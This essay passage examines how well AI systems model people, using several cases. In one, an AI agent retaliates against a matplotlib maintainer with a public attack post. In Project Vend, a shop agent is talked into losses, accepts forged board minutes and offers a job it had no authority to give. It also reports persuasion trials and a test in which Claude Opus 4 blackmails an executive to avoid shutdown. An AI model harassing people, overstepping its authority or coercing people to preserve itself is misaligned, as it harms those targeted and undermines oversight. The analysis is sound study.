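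Shambaugh adds that the project required a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work for volunteer reviewers. It isn't clear how much of this an agent could have learned from the written rules. A November 2025 copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* tells people who use AI to make sure they understand their changes and can explain them. It doesn't mention agents or say that newcomers' tasks are closed to AI. By June 2026, Matplotlib had barred agents from opening pull requests and said it would close AI-generated ones for "good first issues".

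Shambaugh replied to the agent that the guide, the project's introductory page and the comments on the task would each have explained the decision. He was probably wrong about the guide, unless the maintainers had changed it by February. But he also told the agent that it could have asked for an explanation.

### The agent's account of his motives

The agent instead searched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. It then linked to the post in a comment under the closed request, where it told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" and said his prejudice was hurting matplotlib (quoted in Willison, 2026).

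The log lists the rejection as an "obstacle encountered" and the blog post as a "counterattack". Its claims about Shambaugh and the project compare poorly with what the maintainers have said:

| The agent's claim | The maintainers' account |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh acted from "ego and insecurity" | He had found the speed-up himself and left it for a beginner |
| He was a hypocrite, because the project had accepted his own 25% speed-up | The project had set this task aside to teach newcomers, so the size of the speed-up didn't decide the matter |
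| Only the quality of the code should count | Reviewers' time, trust and bringing in new members count too |
| Appealing to the other maintainers might help | He was applying the project's policy |

The agent also misjudged the code's value to the project. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile and dependent on the machine to be worth having. But Shambaugh had made the same mistake when he wrote up the task.

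The agent got some facts right, including that Shambaugh had contributed several similar improvements. It used these as evidence that he was protecting his position. But someone who wanted to keep performance work for himself would be unlikely to write up an easy speed-up and offer it to a stranger, and the agent did not address this in its log. Its research made its attack more specific but did not correct its explanation of his motives. If the third view is right, this is how we would expect a capable system with an adversary model to fail.

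Pressuring Shambaugh was also unlikely to work, because other maintainers shared the policy and could have closed the request themselves, much like the other objectors in the school example.

The log isn't a reliable record of what caused the attack, since a language model can write angrily about gatekeeping by imitating online arguments in its training text. The published attack is better evidence of how the agent saw Shambaugh, because it was something the agent did and it fits the hostile account in the log. But an agent with no settled view of him might have done the same if its instructions encouraged it to fight back.

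### The reaction, the apology and the operator

Shambaugh estimates, without having counted, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. He says this generally happened when people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog, and less when they had read his account or the full discussion. The agent therefore seems to have persuaded a fair number of strangers but nobody who could accept its code. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article.

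The agent published an apology but left the original attack online. It is hard to tell whether its view of Shambaugh had changed, because it could have apologized just to follow an instruction. Its operator, who came forward anonymously some days later, claims to have told it "you should act more professional" after hearing about the negative reaction.

The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's account, in which the agent had instructions to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

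The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to let humans or other AI systems "bully or intimidate" it. These lines may have contributed to the adversary model by leading the agent to expect bullies. The file also included an instruction not to be an asshole, but this evidently had less effect on the agent's behavior. Nobody has established who wrote the more combative lines, since OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves.

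Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. He reports that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night, which gives some support to the first explanation. But an agent can also work all night on orders it received in the evening. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but points out that a person could easily prompt one to do it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) similarly objects that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

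If the operator ordered the attack, the misjudgement was largely the operator's, and the incident is better evidence of what the agent was willing to write than of how well it modelled people. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and it isn't publicly known which one wrote the attack, so the incident can't be tied to a particular level of capability.

### A shop that wanted to please

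Anthropic had found nearly the opposite fault a year earlier. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. It was supposed to make a profit, but its net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800.

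Customers persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when about 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

A discount like that can easily turn a shop's profit into a loss. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50, a 25% discount lowers the price to about $1.88, and the shop loses about 12 cents on each drink. To detect the problem, Claudius had to account for who its customers were as a group, as well as what each of them was asking for.

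Claudius also missed customers' intentions when acting on them would have made the shop money. Someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs about $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Besides being too generous, it responded pleasantly to what people wrote without working out what they would pay or whether they were joking.

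Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what users asked. Claudius behaved as if its customers' aims never conflicted with its own, which is the reverse of an adversary model. Its customers liked the shop, but they also liked getting things for free, and some enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. A little of the suspicion that is useful in price negotiations would have helped.

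### Better models or better procedures

The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025). Money-losing weeks became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed the model, tools and procedures at the same time.

| Change | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | No separate test |
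| Claudius could see what stock had cost, keep customer records and search the web more effectively | No separate test |
| Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote | Anthropic considered this one of the most useful changes |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

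The most revealing change was the addition of an AI chief executive, which Anthropic introduced to put pressure on Claudius to make money. The chief executive approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on Claude, so they probably shared an eagerness to please, which would have made the chief executive less effective as a check on Claudius.

The compulsory checks could have raised profits without improving the agent's understanding of customers. A shop assistant who has to look up the cost before agreeing a price will make fewer loss-making sales, even if they still believe every hard-luck story. Separating the effect of the model from that of the tools and procedures would take at least two more shops, one with the old model and the new tools and procedures, and one with the new model and the old ones. Without them, the rise in profits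 is evidence that the combined changes worked, but only weak evidence that newer models understand customers better.

Some failures in the second phase suggest that understanding was still a problem. An employee proposed a contract that would fix the price now for a bulk purchase of onions later. The agents were keen until somebody pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Claude can very likely explain that law when asked, so this looks like another case of a model not using what it knows. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum.

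In late 2025, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in their newsroom and got it to give away most of its stock. When a chief-executive agent tried to restore order, the journalists produced forged board minutes suspending its powers, and both agents accepted them. The agents recognised that a board can overrule a chief executive, but they either could not check that the board had met or were not inclined to.

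### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Persuasion trials test a narrower skill than running a shop, but they measure it much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

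The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, and 56 elite debaters. Each debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems were instructed to persuade by providing information.

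For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI system, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
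| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Unrestricted AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

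The other two experiments used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour. AI was also better than them at changing opinions, and it was more than three times as effective at raising real donations for Save the Children. The canvassers had a week's notice but, unlike the debaters, no paid preparation or practice, so the comparison was less favourable to them.

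Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result comes closer to testing this than the opinion results do, because donors gave up money. But many people want to help children, and a donor who is glad to have given hasn't obviously acted against their own interests, so the prediction could still be right.

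Debating in text also suits a language model. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while an AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, they could have said around 240 words in that time. The gap might therefore be smaller in a spoken debate, or on a doorstep, where canvassers can also see whom they are talking to.

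### Arguments or an understanding of the listener

An AI system might persuade someone by working out what would change that person's mind, or by supplying so many relevant facts that almost anyone would find some of them convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the second explanation by making an AI system write about 51 words per reply and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

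The restriction cut the AI's output from around 1,900 words per conversation to about 330, close to the coached debaters' roughly 290. These figures multiply the average length of a reply by the average number of replies. With similar amounts of text, the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive. The researchers limited length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more.

The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), as one would expect if it works by telling people things they hadn't heard. The coached debaters' result fits this explanation less well. They made 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before but gained only one point, which wasn't statistically significant. That was fewer than two extra claims, though, so the increase may have been too small to have a clear effect.

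*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several possible sources of influence across 19 language models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 British participants.

| Source of influence | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 points |
| Post-training for persuasion | Up to 51% more persuasive |
| Choice of instructions, with "use information" the best | Up to 27% more persuasive |
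| Personalising messages to the listener | About 0.4 points |

Scale helps, as the first view predicts, but developers can get larger gains from how they train and instruct a model. Personalisation adds the least, which suggests that influence doesn't depend much on a detailed picture of each listener. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that 500 answers about a person barely improved the accuracy of that person's digital twin.

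The instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and someone who hears many claims in a few minutes has little time to check them.

Some evidence still suggests that models respond usefully to the listener. In the *Levers* experiments, conversations persuaded people about 40 to 50% more than a single message of around 200 words did. Part of that advantage may come from answering objections, though a conversation also contains more material. The most effective kind of post-training used a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade the listener most. This second model is a social model, even if it mainly captures what persuades people in general.

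The tie with the debaters is also impressive because people who had spent years learning to read an audience had no advantage over a language model writing at the same pace as them. Either the model read its listeners about as well as they did, or reading the listener doesn't matter much in a short text conversation. Researchers could test this by showing some participants replies that the AI had written for someone else with the same starting opinion. If those replies worked nearly as well, most of the persuasion would be coming from the arguments themselves.

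These results fit the idea that systems learn persuasion before institutional politics. For the village school, they suggest an AI system could write to an undecided parent and shift her opinion quite effectively. The trials didn't test whether she would still hold that opinion at the council meeting, after talking to other parents and learning that the same system had written to all of them.

### How much one case can show

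One well-documented case can refute a sweeping claim. If an agent acted on its own against Shambaugh, systems that can write working code don't always respond sensibly to a refusal. Project Vend shows that a model can be fluent and well informed and still let its customers talk it into losing money.

Neither case shows how often such behaviour occurs. Suppose one agent retaliated after maintainers closed its pull request. The rate would be 2% if maintainers had closed 50 pull requests from agents and 0.002% if they had closed 50,000, but the news reports would look the same because agents that accept a refusal politely rarely make the news. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like his, but he was writing within weeks of OpenClaw's release, so this is weak evidence of how common such attacks would become.

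A few months without attacks wouldn't settle the matter either. If researchers watched 300 agents have their work rejected and saw no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a 1% rate might be too high for a project that rejects agents' work every day.

Project Vend's customers were also unusual, since most of them worked for an AI company, knew they were part of an experiment and enjoyed testing it. Ordinary shoppers might try fewer tricks, though a shop open to the public would also attract professional scammers. The persuasion trials avoid most of these problems because they assigned thousands of people at random, but they tested only short text conversations.

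Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) repeatedly tested 16 models in scenarios set in an invented company. In 96% of runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. The executive was a scripted character who couldn't challenge the threat, tell a colleague or go to the police, so the tests measure models' willingness to coerce people but don't measure how accurately they predict what real people would do next.
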